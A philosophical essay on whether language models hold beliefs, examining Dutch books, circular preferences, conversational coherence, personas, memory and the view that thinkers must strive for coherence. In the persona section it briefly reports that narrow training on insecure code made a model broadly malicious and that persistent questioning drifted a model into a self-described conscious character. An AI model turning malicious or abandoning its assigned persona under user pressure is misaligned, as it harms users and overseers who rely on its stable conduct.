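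Suppose a bookmaker offers bets that pay 100 dollars, and asks the model for the price at which it would either buy or sell each one. The model's prices are 30 dollars for the bet on Ann, 40 for the bet on Bea, and 30 for the bet that either of them wins. The bookmaker sells it the first two bets for 70 dollars in total and buys the third from it for 30, so the model is 40 dollars down before the race starts. If Ann or Bea wins, the model collects 100 dollars on one bet and pays out 100 on another. If Cal wins, nobody pays anything. The model is still 40 dollars down in every case. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

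A person with the same uncertainty could avoid the loss by averaging the hypotheses instead of picking the likeliest. For Ann, the calculation is

.4 × 30% + .3 × 10% + .3 × 20% = 21%.

The same method gives 25% for Bea and 46% for the pair. Since 21 and 25 add up to 46, no set of bets at these prices guarantees a loss.

The size of the loss also matters for a theory that requires only a large degree of coherence. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes grading a model's probabilities by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee, relative to the total size of the bets. In Goldstein's example, this is 40 dollars on three 100-dollar bets, or about 13%. If the model had priced the pair at 69 dollars instead of 30, it would still be open to a Dutch book, but the guaranteed profit would be only 0.3%, and few people's probabilities would do better.

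### A circle of preferences

In Goldstein's other main example, a model must choose between actions A, B and C, two at a time, and it spreads its probability over several rankings of the three. The middle column of the table gives his numbers, and the last column gives a different set for comparison.

| Ranking, best first | Goldstein's example | Another uncertain model |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | .4 | .4 |
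| A, C, B | 0 | .2 |
| B, A, C | 0 | .2 |
| B, C, A | .2 | .1 |
| C, A, B | .2 | .1 |
| C, B, A | .2 | 0 |

In Goldstein's example, A ranks above B in two of the rankings, whose probabilities add up to .4 + .2 = .6. B ranks above C with probability .4 + .2 = .6, and C ranks above A with probability .2 + .2 + .2 = .6. Under greedy selection, the model therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Someone could exploit this with a money pump. The model starts with B, pays a little to swap it for A, pays again to swap A for C, and pays a third time to swap C for B, so it ends up with B again and less money.

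The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections in 1785. A majority of voters can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even though each voter has a sensible ranking. Goldstein's claim that a model must produce such circles once it spreads its probability over enough rankings is too strong, as the last column of the table shows. That model spreads its probability over five rankings instead of four, and its most probable ranking still has a probability of .4. But it chooses A over B with a probability of .7, B over C with .7, and A over C with .8, so its choices follow a single ranking. More options would not change this, since a model can give some probability to every ranking of a hundred options and still make pairwise choices that never form a circle.

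Uncertainty thus makes circles possible, and how often they occur depends on how the probabilities are distributed. William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn calculated in 1976 that if every way of dividing a very large electorate among the six rankings of three candidates is equally likely, majority votes form a circle in one case out of sixteen. Nothing suggests that training distributes a model's probabilities this randomly, but the figure shows that frequent uncertainty can still produce few circles.

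Chatbots usually pick words at random in proportion to their probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. Goldstein thinks this makes matters worse, and in one respect it does, because the model may give opposite answers to the same question. A trader could then charge it for swapping A for B and, if it later gave the opposite answer, charge it again for swapping back. But random selection makes circular preferences less regular. If the model in Goldstein's example makes its three choices independently, they form a circle 28% of the time (.6³ + .4³), whereas they form one every time if it always takes the most likely word.

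### Whether human errors are different

Goldstein accepts that people may have circular preferences too, and that no sensible theory denies them beliefs for that reason. He is concerned with what best explains the failures. He imagines an organism that does what best serves its desires, given its beliefs, in 95% of its decisions, and picks at random in the remaining 5%. No theory would predict it better than one that attributes those beliefs and desires and allows for some noise. He thinks human errors result from particular biases that interfere with an otherwise orderly pattern. A language model's errors fit neither description, because the model produces both its coherent and incoherent answers by the same rule, which is to produce words according to their probabilities.

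There is some evidence that models' mistakes differ from people's. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave seven models tasks that psychologists designed to reveal human biases. The models often answered irrationally, but not in the way people typically do. Those models are now old, and if Cherniak is right, mistakes that people would not make are only weak evidence against belief.

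Goldstein's rule also explains less than it seems to. Like a prediction based on every neuron in a person's brain, it doesn't rule out beliefs, and it leaves open why the probabilities are what they are. Goldstein agrees that more can be said about where word probabilities come from. If the best account of them includes what the model takes to be true and what it aims at, beliefs and desires are part of the explanation.

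Goldstein mentions an alternative in a footnote but doesn't pursue it. Psychologists and economists often model people as choosing at random, with better options more likely. In the simplest version, if a man picks tea over coffee 70% of the time and coffee over cocoa 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3 in each case. Multiplying them gives odds of 49 to 9 for tea over cocoa, so he should pick tea about 84% of the time. A language model whose word probabilities followed this rule would fit Goldstein's description of his organism, which pursues what it values with some noise. Greedy selection, which always takes the most probable word, would remove the noise. The model in Goldstein's own example breaks the rule, because it chooses A over C only 40% of the time when the rule requires 69%. Choosing words by probability is compatible with both patterns, but researchers can test whether real models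 behave more like the tea drinker or like Goldstein's example.

### Whether training removes the uncertainty

Goldstein considers several ways a model might escape his results. It could work out the averages internally and then put all its probability on the answer "21%" for Ann, "25%" for Bea and "46%" for the pair. It would not need to be certain, because by his analysis greedy selection gives coherent answers whenever one coherent set of answers has more than half of the probability.

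He replies that training works against this. Text about probabilities is as varied as text about anything else, so a program that learns to predict text does best by spreading probability over many continuations, and developers often add a penalty for overconfident predictions. He concedes that a model certain of such answers may be conceptually possible. This makes the "never" in his title hard to defend. Models already put nearly all their probability on a single answer when the context determines it, as after "2 + 2 =". Nothing in next-word prediction prevents a model from treating "What is the chance that Ann will win?" as another question with one right answer.

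A model could also give up semantic coherence and force its answers to agree. If it has said "no" to whether Ann will win and "no" to whether Bea will, it could also say "no" to whether one of them will. Goldstein objects that it would then predict text less well, because many writers who discuss the race will expect one of the two to win. Another problem is that the model would have to say that Cal, the only other runner, will win, although it considers Cal the least likely winner. It would therefore have little reason to accept its answers, even though they are consistent.

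Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers instead of for predicting existing text, weakens Goldstein's case further. He considers it irrelevant because the trained model still chooses words by their probabilities. He is right about that, and his examples apply to any model whose probabilities have the right pattern, but his reasons for expecting that pattern are mostly about learning to imitate text. Rewarding accurate forecasts also favors consistent ones, because the events being forecast can't contradict each other. Andrews reports a study in which this kind of training made forecasts more consistent, even though consistency itself wasn't rewarded. Andrews suggests that developers could also train for coherence directly, by penalizing a model in proportion to the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against its forecasts.

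Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Such a model could list the three hypotheses, calculate the average and write "21%", and it would then almost certainly give that as its final answer. But in a new conversation it might think of different hypotheses or weigh them differently, and arrive at a figure for Bea that doesn't fit the one for Ann. The uncertainty would then affect the reasoning instead of the final word. The evidence Andrews reviews is consistent with this. One group found that models that used more reasoning came closer to the axioms of rational choice, and another found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reason at length.

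### Coherent probabilities inside the model

The first of Goldstein's assumptions grants language models a good deal of coherence. In the example of the race, .4 for Ann and .4 for Bea add up to exactly .8 for the pair, and the conflict arises only when the program turns these numbers into "yes" or "no". Perhaps the numbers, and not the words, are the model's beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, define a model's credence in a claim *p*, meaning how strongly it believes *p*, as

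cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*)).

Here as(*p*) is the total probability that the model gives to "yes", "yeah" and other ways of agreeing when asked whether *p* is true, and ds(*p*) is the total for ways of disagreeing. Dividing as(*p*) by as(*p*) + ds(*p*) excludes evasive answers. If a model agrees with probability .6, disagrees with probability .2 and otherwise gives an evasive answer, its credence in *p* is .6 / (.6 + .2) = .75.

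The definition doesn't guarantee that credences cohere. A model could have a credence of .6 in a claim and also .6 in its negation. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this would be a fault only in some models. A model that has only learned to predict text has no reason to be coherent, since the people who wrote the text disagree with each other. Once developers train it to be truthful, it has a reason to be coherent, because contradictory claims cannot all be true.

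For degrees of belief, they rely on a proof by the philosopher James Joyce. Each credence's score is the square of its distance from the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so lower totals are better. A model with credences of .6 in both *p* and not-*p* scores .4² + .6² = .52 whichever of them is true. With .5 in each, it would score .5² + .5² = .50 in either case. Joyce showed that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set scores better in every possible case.

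Hofweber and colleagues use this argument to establish a norm, not a condition for having beliefs. They distinguish systems that the norms of rationality don't apply to, such as toasters, from irrational systems, which are subject to the norms but break them. On their account, a truthful model that contradicts itself is an irrational believer, while Goldstein suspects that it may not be a believer. Hofweber and colleagues also point out that it is hard to tell whether a model contradicts itself because it failed to be rational or because it succeeded in learning incoherent text. In a related experiment, they trained a new model on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could control, and found that the model's probabilities followed the degree of incoherence in the text.

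Goldstein objects that inner probabilities are not beliefs because beliefs must work together with desires to produce action, and that even if the probabilities are coherent, the outputs they cause are not. Other philosophers agree that coherence inside the model is not enough. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* gives four conditions for counting an internal state as a belief, including that it coheres with other such states and that the system typically uses it to produce its output.

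The objection about outputs depends on how much room a model has to produce coherent ones. Goldstein asks readers to imagine being trapped inside a language model, able to control only its word probabilities. Friends outside would try to work out the prisoner's beliefs from the bets the program accepts, and would fail because the bets are incoherent. This example is better evidence that a believer can behave incoherently than it is for Goldstein's conclusion. It also overlooks that a prisoner with full control of the probabilities could put all the probability on "21 dollars" when asked about Ann, which would make the bets coherent. The prisoner can't avoid incoherent bets only if something else keeps the probabilities spread out.

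### Coherence within one conversation

All of Goldstein's results assume a new conversation for each question. If the user asks every question in the same conversation, the model's earlier answers of 30% for Ann and 40% for Bea are in its context, and a good model will then give 70% for "Ann or Bea". Goldstein therefore distinguishes the agent of the model, which he thinks will be incoherent, from the agent of the context, which exists for one conversation and may be fully coherent.

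But this coherence can depend on the order of the questions. Suppose the model treats each answer it has given as true. If the user asks about Ann first, the model answers 30%, which fits only hypothesis 1, and it then gives Bea 40% and the pair 70%. If the user asks about the pair first, the model answers 30%, which rules out hypothesis 1. Its other answers then come from hypothesis 2 or 3, on which Ann's and Bea's chances add up to 30%. Each conversation is coherent, but the pair gets 70% in one and 30% in the other only because the user asked the questions in a different order. The answers change without new evidence, much like the moods that Bernard Williams contrasted with beliefs.

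Goldstein compares such a model to a resolute chooser, a person who sticks to an earlier choice even when they now prefer something else. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but has already chosen A over B and B over C, can refuse to swap A for C. This protects them from the money pump, but Goldstein leaves open whether their preferences have become coherent or are still circular and no longer determine the choice.

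The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and two colleagues gave a similar example in "Role play with large language models" (2023). A chatbot playing twenty questions says that it has thought of an object, answers a series of questions and then names an object that fits every answer. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits just as well. The conversation is coherent, but the chatbot never settled on an object. A person who played this way would be making up each answer and checking it against the earlier ones.

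However, models sometimes plan ahead. *Where is the Mind?* describes how Anthropic's model Claude wrote a line to rhyme with one that ended in "grab it". Before Claude wrote the first word, an internal pattern that stood for "rabbit" was already active, and it then steered the line toward that ending. A coherent conversation may therefore come from a plan, from constant checking against the text so far, or from both. A researcher would have to look inside the model or run the same step many times to tell which.

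### Which thing has to cohere

Shanahan and his colleagues used the game to support their comparison of a chatbot to an actor who can play a vast range of characters. They warned against attributing the characters' beliefs to the model that plays them. On this view, a model that says yes as one character and no as another contradicts itself no more than an actor who plays both Othello and Iago. Andrews would similarly give the model one fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each set of test questions, because it is unclear whether probabilities should agree across roles.

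*Where is the Mind?* argues that some characters change a model more deeply than others. A model can play Charles Darwin convincingly while its internal marking of claims as true or false stays mostly the same. Training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, can make it malicious in general, and the marking then changes more widely. The paper reserves the word "persona" for stable profiles like this one and the helpful assistant. Personas can also change during a conversation. In one experiment, a user kept asking a model about its own experience, and the model gradually moved from the assistant to a character that called itself conscious. The paper takes seriously the view that such a conversation contains two successive minds, which don't have to agree with each other.

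Chalmers gives more weight to continuity. He wants whatever we talk to when we use a chatbot to persist through the conversation. He considers the hardware a poor candidate, because one conversation can move between data centres and one chip can handle many conversations at once. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his comparison of a chatbot to an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart although many machines store and update it. His own candidate is the thread, a series of steps that each receive the conversation so far from the previous step. If a persona changes partway through a thread, Chalmers would say a single quasi-agent has changed its quasi-beliefs.

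Congdon (*On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, 2025) doubts that even threads have much unity. Some services send different messages in the same conversation to different models, and a program could in principle switch models after every token. Congdon has not tried this but expects the text would still be coherent. If he is right, a coherent conversation is weak evidence that a single thinker produced it, because any competent writer can continue a text without contradicting it.

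Each of these proposals could also make the requirement of coherence too easy to meet. Chalmers lists coherence of apparent beliefs and desires among his reasons for choosing one candidate over another, and so do those who favour personas. If philosophers call whichever part of the system is coherent the thinker, the thinker will be coherent because of how they chose it. Davidson faced the same problem with divided minds, and answered it by limiting how finely an interpreter may divide them. Goldstein and Harvey Lederman set a similar limit in later work on what ChatGPT wants. They attribute beliefs and desires to the model as it runs in a single conversation, provided that the attributions are simple and predict well, and that the interpreter doesn't divide the system too finely.

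We can use bets to choose the unit without assuming that it is coherent. In the example where the order of the questions mattered, a bettor could buy the bet on Ann or Bea for 30 dollars in one conversation and sell it for 70 in the other. If the conversations have separate accounts, the bettor has only profited from a disagreement, as they could with two people who disagreed. But if a company runs both conversations and pays from a single account, it is certain to lose 40 dollars, even though each conversation was coherent. So the conversations need to agree only if they are conducted on behalf of the same party. An observer can find that out without first deciding where the mind is.

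### What memory changes

Goldstein's distinction between the model and the conversation is less sharp when a chatbot carries notes from one conversation to the next. If the notes record that it gave Ann 30% and Bea 40%, it can give the pair 70% a week later, just as it could within the first conversation. The natural unit is then the whole series of conversations that share the notes. This is close to the thread Chalmers describes, since he compares the link between its steps to memory, though he has in mind a link through the full conversation rather than a summary.

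Notes preserve less than a continuing conversation does. *Where is the Mind?* points out that a model stores internal states for every token in a conversation and draws on them in later steps. If another computer takes over with the same model, it can rebuild nearly identical states from the full text. The paper also reports a small experiment that changed only the stored states from a model's own earlier turns and left the text alone. Asked ten times who it was, the original called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, while the altered version called itself a "language model" every time. A model could recover few of these states from a short note, so a chatbot could repeat last week's figure for Ann without recovering the considerations that had led to it.

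Memory can also make a model less coherent as a whole while making each series of conversations more coherent. Suppose one user's notes contain the claim that astronauts have seen the Great Wall from the Moon, and another user's notes contain the claim that they have not. Without memory, the model would usually give both users the same answer in a new conversation, but with memory, the chatbot may give them different answers for months while staying consistent with each user.

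## The view that only striving for coherence is required

Nobody has found a threshold for how much coherence a thinker needs, partly because the question is about the attitudes a thinker has at a given moment. The striving view is instead about what a thinker does when its attitudes conflict.

### Kant's projected unity

The idea goes back to the Enlightenment. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant describes the chemists of his day, who had reduced all salts to acids and alkalis, and the many kinds of earth to three and then to two. They still suspected that a single kind lay behind the rest, though no observation had shown this. Kant thinks reason always works this way, looking for a system in which everything known falls under as few principles as possible. He calls this system "only a projected unity", a problem to work on and not something already given.

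He compares the goal to a point behind a mirror. Light seems to come from objects behind the glass, and although nothing is there, the illusion lets us see what is behind us. In the same way, separate lines of inquiry seem to converge on one complete system. Nobody will reach it, but aiming at it leads people to connect what they know.

Kant calls this use of the idea regulative and denies that the idea is ever constitutive, whereas Queloz holds that striving for systematic thought is constitutive of thinking. The two claims are compatible, because Kant means that the idea of complete unity does not describe any object, while Queloz means that an activity not guided at all by the ideal would not be thinking. Kant comes close to saying the same when he writes that without the law requiring us to seek unity, we would have no reason, no coherent use of the understanding and no sufficient test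 of empirical truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Account of Reason* illustrates the last point with a woman who sees that her ticket does not match her belief about it. She has to conclude that the belief was false, because it and what she now sees cannot both belong to a single experience of one world.

Scholars disagree about how much this passage establishes. Hamid writes in *Reason in Kant's Theory of Cognition* that the usual reading treats the principles of unity as advice on scientific method. On that reading, a mind that ignored them would do poor science but would still be thinking. Hamid defends a stronger reading, on which a concept gets its content from the inferences it permits, so no concept exists outside a system of concepts. Chulanon, in *Kant on the Theoretical Use of the Ideas of Reason*, links the ideas of reason to comprehension, meaning knowledge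 that includes understanding why things are so. If that is their main role, something that never sought unity would lack explanations but might still have beliefs.

Hamid's reading supports the striving view more than the others do. But the unity the chemists wanted was mainly principledness and parsimony. A chatbot that answers both yes and no to the same question has failed at something more basic. The best argument about that kind of failure uses an example about a stick.

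### The stick in the pond

In a lecture on Hegel, the philosopher Robert Brandom gives the example of a woman who sees a stick half under water and comes to believe that it is bent. She pulls it out and comes to believe that it is straight. All along, she has believed that the stick is rigid and that taking it out of the water won't change its shape. These beliefs can't all be true. When she notices this, she gives up the belief that the stick is bent, perhaps because she trusts her eyes more when she isn't looking through water.

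Brandom thinks that noticing the conflict is already an achievement. There is no conflict if one stick is bent and another is straight, so by treating her two beliefs as incompatible, the woman treats them as beliefs about the same stick, even if she never puts this into words. When she then drops one of the beliefs, she treats the bent shape as a mere appearance and the straight shape as how the stick really is. In practice, she is holding her beliefs to a standard outside them, and for Brandom this is what it takes to treat a belief as representing something.

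In Queloz's reverse case, someone sees the stick as bent and then as straight, takes it to be rigid, and is completely indifferent to the conflict. This person does not treat the two appearances as appearances of one object. Queloz infers that if people were indifferent to every conflict among their perceptions and judgments, those states would not be about anything definite, and the people would no longer be thinking about the world. Tyler Burge denies that perceiving an object requires any such concern about conflicts, so the argument may be safer if it is limited to judgments.

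Queloz extends the point to robots that combine vision with language. Developers can train such a robot so that a picture of an apple and the word "apple" produce similar internal patterns, but he thinks this is not enough. Suppose the camera shows an apple on the table while a message says the table is empty. Unless the robot treats the mismatch as something to correct, it is not treating the picture and the message as information about the same table.

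Indifference is harder to identify than the example suggests. A man who thinks that water softens wood, or that somebody has swapped the sticks, will see no conflict between "bent" and "straight", so his calm is not evidence of indifference. To call him indifferent, an observer must first establish that he takes the stick to be rigid and to be the same one, and so must already credit him with several beliefs. An observer can therefore easily find a believer who is indifferent to a particular conflict, but nobody can point to one who is indifferent to all conflicts, and if Queloz is right, no such believer exists.

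### The argument about language models

Queloz intends the requirement to be low. He takes the contrast between systematic and unsystematic intellects from the eighteenth-century philosopher Christian Wolff. A man with an unsystematic intellect may never have asked how his views on taxes fit with his views on charity, and may have no interest in general principles. But if he notices that he believes both that the bakery closes at five and that it closes at six, he will want to know which is true. On Queloz's view, even an unsystematic intellect must be "bothered by contradictions" in this way to count as an intellect.

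The argument can be set out in six steps.

1. A sentence expresses a belief or another attitude only if it has a definite content, so that it is about something.
2. Judgments have definite content only if whoever makes them treats conflicts among them as a problem, as the example of the stick suggests.
3. So anything that is completely indifferent to consistency and coherence has no attitudes.
4. People have attitudes, although their thinking is never fully systematic. So thinking requires striving for systematic unity, not achieving it.
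5. None of this depends on conscious experience, so it applies to artificial systems as well.
6. So a language model must at least be interpretable as striving for systematic integration if its sentences are to be interpretable as expressing attitudes.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because Davidson and Dennett never required full coherence and so can accept that humans are inconsistent. To refute them, Queloz would need an example of a thinker whose attitudes mostly conflict and who has them only because she works hard to repair them. Such a person is difficult to describe. A woman who learns that her husband has been a spy for twenty years may have to rethink most of what she believed about her marriage, but her beliefs about streets, prices and the weather remain as orderly as before. The argument therefore supports adding striving to the conditions for thought more clearly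 than it supports dropping large-scale coherence from them.

The conclusion is also about being interpretable as having attitudes, while the first three steps are about having them. Interpretationists take these to be the same. Queloz adds that completely disjointed output destroys an observer's impression of dealing with a thinker. But impressions can mislead, so anyone who rejects interpretationism will have to rely on the argument about content.

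Queloz defines striving by two robust dispositions. The system must tend to produce outputs that conform to the dimensions of systematicity. It must also tend to detect and correct or mitigate departures from those dimensions, either through its own mechanisms or in response to outside feedback. He adds that consistency matters most for counting as a thinker, along with a limited degree of coherence and principledness. On his account, striving requires neither desires nor consciousness. He compares it to the way a language model tends to write grammatical sentences and correct ungrammatical ones. We can call this striving for grammaticality without supposing that the model cares about grammar.

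The comparison makes "striving" easier to understand, though it also raises the worry that very simple devices strive in this sense. It gives less reason to expect language models to strive for consistency. A model can get its grammar right one sentence at a time, and most of the text it learned from is grammatical. Contradictions usually arise between sentences, sometimes in different conversations, and the training text contains many of them. So a model could be excellent at grammar and still do very little about its contradictions.

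Part (a) of the definition brings Queloz's view closer to the achievement view than the word "striving" suggests, because a system with a robust disposition to produce consistent outputs will normally produce them. The child who makes mostly illegal chess moves, but takes each one back when told, has the second disposition but arguably lacks the first. The two views still differ when something interferes with the disposition. Glass wrapped in foam is fragile even though it doesn't break, and a chatbot might likewise be disposed toward consistency even though a persistent user gets it to contradict itself.

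According to Queloz, a model's sentences express attitudes only if the model shows some sign of striving for coherence. A model that meets this condition may still lack attitudes for some other reason, for instance because Davidson was right that meaning requires a history of dealing with people and objects. A model that sometimes affirms both sides of a contradiction and has no tendency to resolve it may be interpretable as a thinker only some of the time. Queloz does not conclude that developers must make every model meet the condition. Someone who uses a chatbot as a companion may want it to come across as having its own perspective, while a programmer may be content with a pattern-matcher.

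Nobody appears to have published a reply to this argument as of December 2026. The argument's weakest point is probably the inference from "not indifferent to conflict" to "disposed to correct it".

### Noticing a conflict without repairing it

A man with severe amnesia forgets everything within minutes. In the morning he says that the back door is locked, and in the afternoon he says that it has been open all day. He never uses one statement to correct the other, because he never has both in mind. Yet whenever he thinks that the door is locked, he looks for the key before trying the handle. His beliefs about the door seem definite, because at any moment each of them rules out the others.

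The man's case does not refute Queloz, since the definition allows for outside feedback and he might well correct himself if someone played him a recording of the morning. But it shows that a thinker can have the disposition for years without ever using it. A chatbot without memory is cut off from its other conversations in much the same way. If nobody shows it both answers, the fact that it has never corrected them is no evidence that it wouldn't.

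A harder case is someone who notices a conflict and leaves it unresolved. Suppose the woman at the pond says the stick can't be both bent and straight, throws it away and never decides which it was. She still treated her two beliefs as beliefs about one stick, and on Brandom's account, noticing the conflict was enough for that. The example therefore gives more direct support for requiring a disposition to recognize conflicts than for requiring a disposition to correct them.

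Brandom can accept this, because he describes repair as an obligation. On his reading of Kant and Hegel, whoever makes a judgment takes on three responsibilities: to reject commitments that are incompatible with it, to accept what follows from it, and to be able to give reasons for it. A subject who admits that two commitments are incompatible also admits that she ought to revise one of them, but she may never do so. Queloz replaces the obligation with a disposition, which researchers can look for in a machine. However, the example then no longer fully supports the requirement.

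A defender of Queloz could reply that if admitting a conflict changed nothing else the woman did, there would be no reason to say that she had admitted it rather than just uttered some words. Presumably she would not bet on the stick's shape or use it to draw a straight line. She has thereby reduced the harm the conflict can do, and the definition counts mitigation as well as correction. This reply seems right, but it supports only the modest condition that recognized conflicts must affect what a thinker later does. It does not show that a thinker must look for conflicts unprompted or resolve most of those it finds. A chatbot that apologized for a contradiction and then relied on both claims in its next answer would fail even the modest condition, at least on that occasion.

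### Whether thinkers must strive in every domain

Suppose an engineer checks every calculation twice, but says contradictory things about the afterlife and is untroubled when a friend points this out. Her beliefs about bridges are still as definite as anyone's. The argument from content shows at most that her remarks about the afterlife don't express beliefs. They may express hope, or loyalty to the people she grew up with. If content depends on fairly local connections among attitudes, then having beliefs about a subject requires striving for coherence only on that subject. A chatbot could then have beliefs about arithmetic but none about its own feelings.

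In some domains, trying to remove every conflict may even be a mistake. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, uses Nicholas Rescher's example of a domain where truths do fit together. A noughts-and-crosses board has a single cross, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Someone who forgets that the cross is not in the right-hand column can work it out from three other facts: there is only one cross, it is not in the top or bottom row, and it is not in the right-hand square of the middle row. When truths are connected like this, a contradiction proves that there is a mistake and often helps to locate it.

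Queloz thinks there are good reasons to doubt that truths about values are connected in this way. Suppose a woman has promised to help her brother move house, but a friend needs her at the hospital the same day. She judges that she ought to do each and knows that she can't do both. She goes to the hospital, and afterward still thinks she owed her brother her help. Her two judgments don't strictly contradict each other, but she can't bring them under one principle without giving up something that seems true. According to value pluralists, who hold that there are many values and that no single one underlies the rest, she need not have made a mistake. Her regret shows that she cares about the conflict, but she isn't correcting anything.

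If the pluralists are right, thought cannot require striving to make all of one's values fit together. Queloz's low threshold is consistent with this, since someone can be bothered by contradictions without wanting a unified theory of ethics. Part (a) of his definition fits less well, because it mentions the dimensions of systematicity without restricting them to domains where truths are systematic.

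Some inconsistencies are reasonable to live with. In 1965, the logician David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in his book but, knowing that he makes mistakes, also believes that at least one is false. The author sees that these beliefs cannot all be true, but he has good reasons for each and does not know which one to give up. If having beliefs required resolving every inconsistency one noticed, careful authors would have no beliefs about the subjects of their books. Makinson's author can still correct a particular error when a reader finds one.

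### Attitudes that cannot survive in full view

Worsnip reaches a similar condition in *What is (in)coherence?*, where he asks what makes a combination of attitudes incoherent. He answers that a set of attitudes is incoherent if and only if having them all partly consists in being disposed, under full transparency, to give up at least one. Full transparency means that the person knows and consciously believes that she has all of the attitudes, without self-deception or a divided mind.

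Worsnip gives the example of a man who intends to tell a friend that her partner is cheating on her. He knows he can only do this by calling her today, but he does not intend to call. This is easy to imagine if he avoids thinking about the call because it would be awkward. But if he cheerfully announced all three things at once, he would seem to be joking. Worsnip concludes that such a person would not really intend to tell his friend, though he might wish to. Intending differs from wishing partly because someone who intends something tends either to form the intention to take the necessary steps or to give up the aim. Similarly, a belief differs from a supposition or a fantasy partly because it is hard to hold on to while openly admitting that the evidence doesn't support it.

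Worsnip's account explains how dispositions to revise could make one attitude a belief and another a mere supposition with the same content. Queloz's argument lacks this explanation, since it ties correction to having any content at all. Worsnip also presents his account as a more precise version of Davidson's view. If Tim wants a beer and heads for the fridge, we infer that he believes there is beer in it. We assume only that his attitudes fit together, as Worsnip thinks people's attitudes tend to do when they are fully aware of them. We don't assume that Tim is right about the beer or that he ought to drink it.

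The disposition to resolve incoherence can be stronger or weaker. People can think quite clearly that they ought to give most of their earnings to charity and still not intend to. Worsnip counts this combination as only mildly incoherent, because other motives can block the disposition.

Worsnip's account supports a narrower conclusion about chatbots than Queloz's does. Suppose a chatbot is shown both of its answers about the Great Wall, agrees that they conflict and still affirms both. Worsnip's account implies that it doesn't believe both, but it might still believe one of them, along with thousands of other things. Only a general lack of striving would support the conclusion that it believes nothing. The account is also difficult to apply to a chatbot at all, because full transparency involves conscious beliefs about one's own attitudes. Pasting an earlier answer into a conversation puts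 the words into the chatbot's context, but it is unclear whether the chatbot then knows what it believes. Queloz avoids this problem by defining striving in terms of outputs.

An obvious objection is that dialetheists, philosophers who hold that some contradictions are true, might calmly profess to believe both a claim and its negation. Worsnip replies that people can be wrong about their own attitudes, and that he finds it hard to make sense of someone who transparently believes both. He adds that anyone who finds this easy to make sense of will probably doubt that the two beliefs are incoherent, in which case the example is not a counterexample. The reply is consistent, but it means that no observation of what people say or do could refute the definition. Worsnip accepts this because he is making a claim about how to interpret such observations. Researchers could therefore use his condition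 to interpret a chatbot's behaviour, but could not use that behaviour to test the condition.

Other philosophers reject the definition. Fink argues in *What (in)coherence is not* that the definition cannot assess every combination of attitudes, and that it makes a person incoherent merely for having a single attitude. Fullhart and Martinez propose in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* that attitudes are coherent, roughly, if it is logically possible for all of them to fit the world together. On their account, whether two beliefs cohere does not depend on what a person is disposed to do about them. If they are right, the nature of coherence gives no reason to expect believers to strive for it, so the striving view needs an argument about belief or its content.

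### The ability to revise and the commitment to do so

Grace Helton argues in "If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It" (2020) that anyone who has a belief must be able to revise it with the psychological mechanisms and skills they already have. This is because people are rationally obliged to revise their beliefs when they have relevant evidence against them, and nobody is obliged to do what they cannot do. On her view, a conviction that someone could not revise in this way, as may be true of some delusions, is a state other than belief.

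Helton's requirement is weaker than Queloz's in one respect, because it requires only the ability to revise a belief, not the disposition to do so. A stubborn man who could change his mind about his neighbour being a thief, but never does, still believes it, though irrationally. Her requirement is stronger in that it applies to each belief separately, so even a thinker who corrects nearly everything has no beliefs that she is unable to revise. It also concerns counter-evidence, which need not involve a conflict between two things that the person already believes.

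Her argument only partly closes the gap between obligation and disposition that separates Brandom from Queloz, because an obligation to revise implies at most an ability to revise. It also depends on the principle that rational obligations never exceed a person's abilities, which philosophers may reject if they think people can fall short of rationality through no fault of their own. For language models, the result depends on what the believer is. A model with fixed weights cannot permanently revise what is stored in them, however good the evidence in a conversation, but the thread of a single conversation may be able to revise a great deal.

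Isaac Levi, who wrote about belief and decision from the 1960s on, would have rejected the principle in that form. He distinguished doxastic commitment, which is what a person has undertaken to believe, from doxastic performance, which is the thoughts, statements and dispositions by which the person lives up to that undertaking or fails to. A student who fully believes the axioms of arithmetic is committed to all their logical consequences, including theorems too long for anyone to read, so she cannot recognize them all. Levi thought she should still do what she can to improve her performance when the occasion calls for it, for instance by training or using a calculator.

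With this distinction, complete coherence can be a standard for real believers, because it applies to their commitments rather than to what they manage to think. The distinction also gives striving a definite goal. When the student finds a mistake in a proof, she brings her performance closer to what she was already committed to, as well as making her statements agree with each other. Queloz's definition covers only performance, so it would count a system as striving if the system tended to produce coherent outputs and remove conflicts, even if it had undertaken no commitments.

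Something can have a commitment without tending to fulfil it, so Levi's distinction makes a chatbot's failures harder to interpret. A chatbot that contradicts itself and does nothing about it may be failing to honour its commitments, or it may have none. To know which, an observer would need some reason, apart from the chatbot's record of correcting itself, to think that it committed itself to anything when it gave its first answer.

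## Views that require neither coherence nor striving

Davidson and Queloz disagree about how coherent a thinker has to be, but both hold that a thought is about something partly because of how the thinker treats other thoughts. Jerry Fodor denied this. If he was right, someone could contradict himself constantly, make no effort to fix it, and still have thoughts with definite contents.

### Concepts without inferences

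Fodor thought of a concept as a mental symbol that gets its content from what reliably causes it. Zebras cause people to think ZEBRA, but so do mules painted with stripes, and a theory that counted every cause would imply that the symbol means "zebra or painted mule". Fodor's answer was that painted mules cause the symbol only because zebras do, whereas zebras would still cause it even if painted mules did not. So the symbol means zebra, and anyone who applies it to a painted mule has made a mistake.

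This account does not depend on what a person believes about zebras. Fodor accepted that people who have the concept of a zebra usually know that zebras are animals, but, as Queloz reports, he held that grasping such connections is not part of having the concept. He also thought that a mind that could not recombine its thoughts was conceivable, though no such mind seems to exist.

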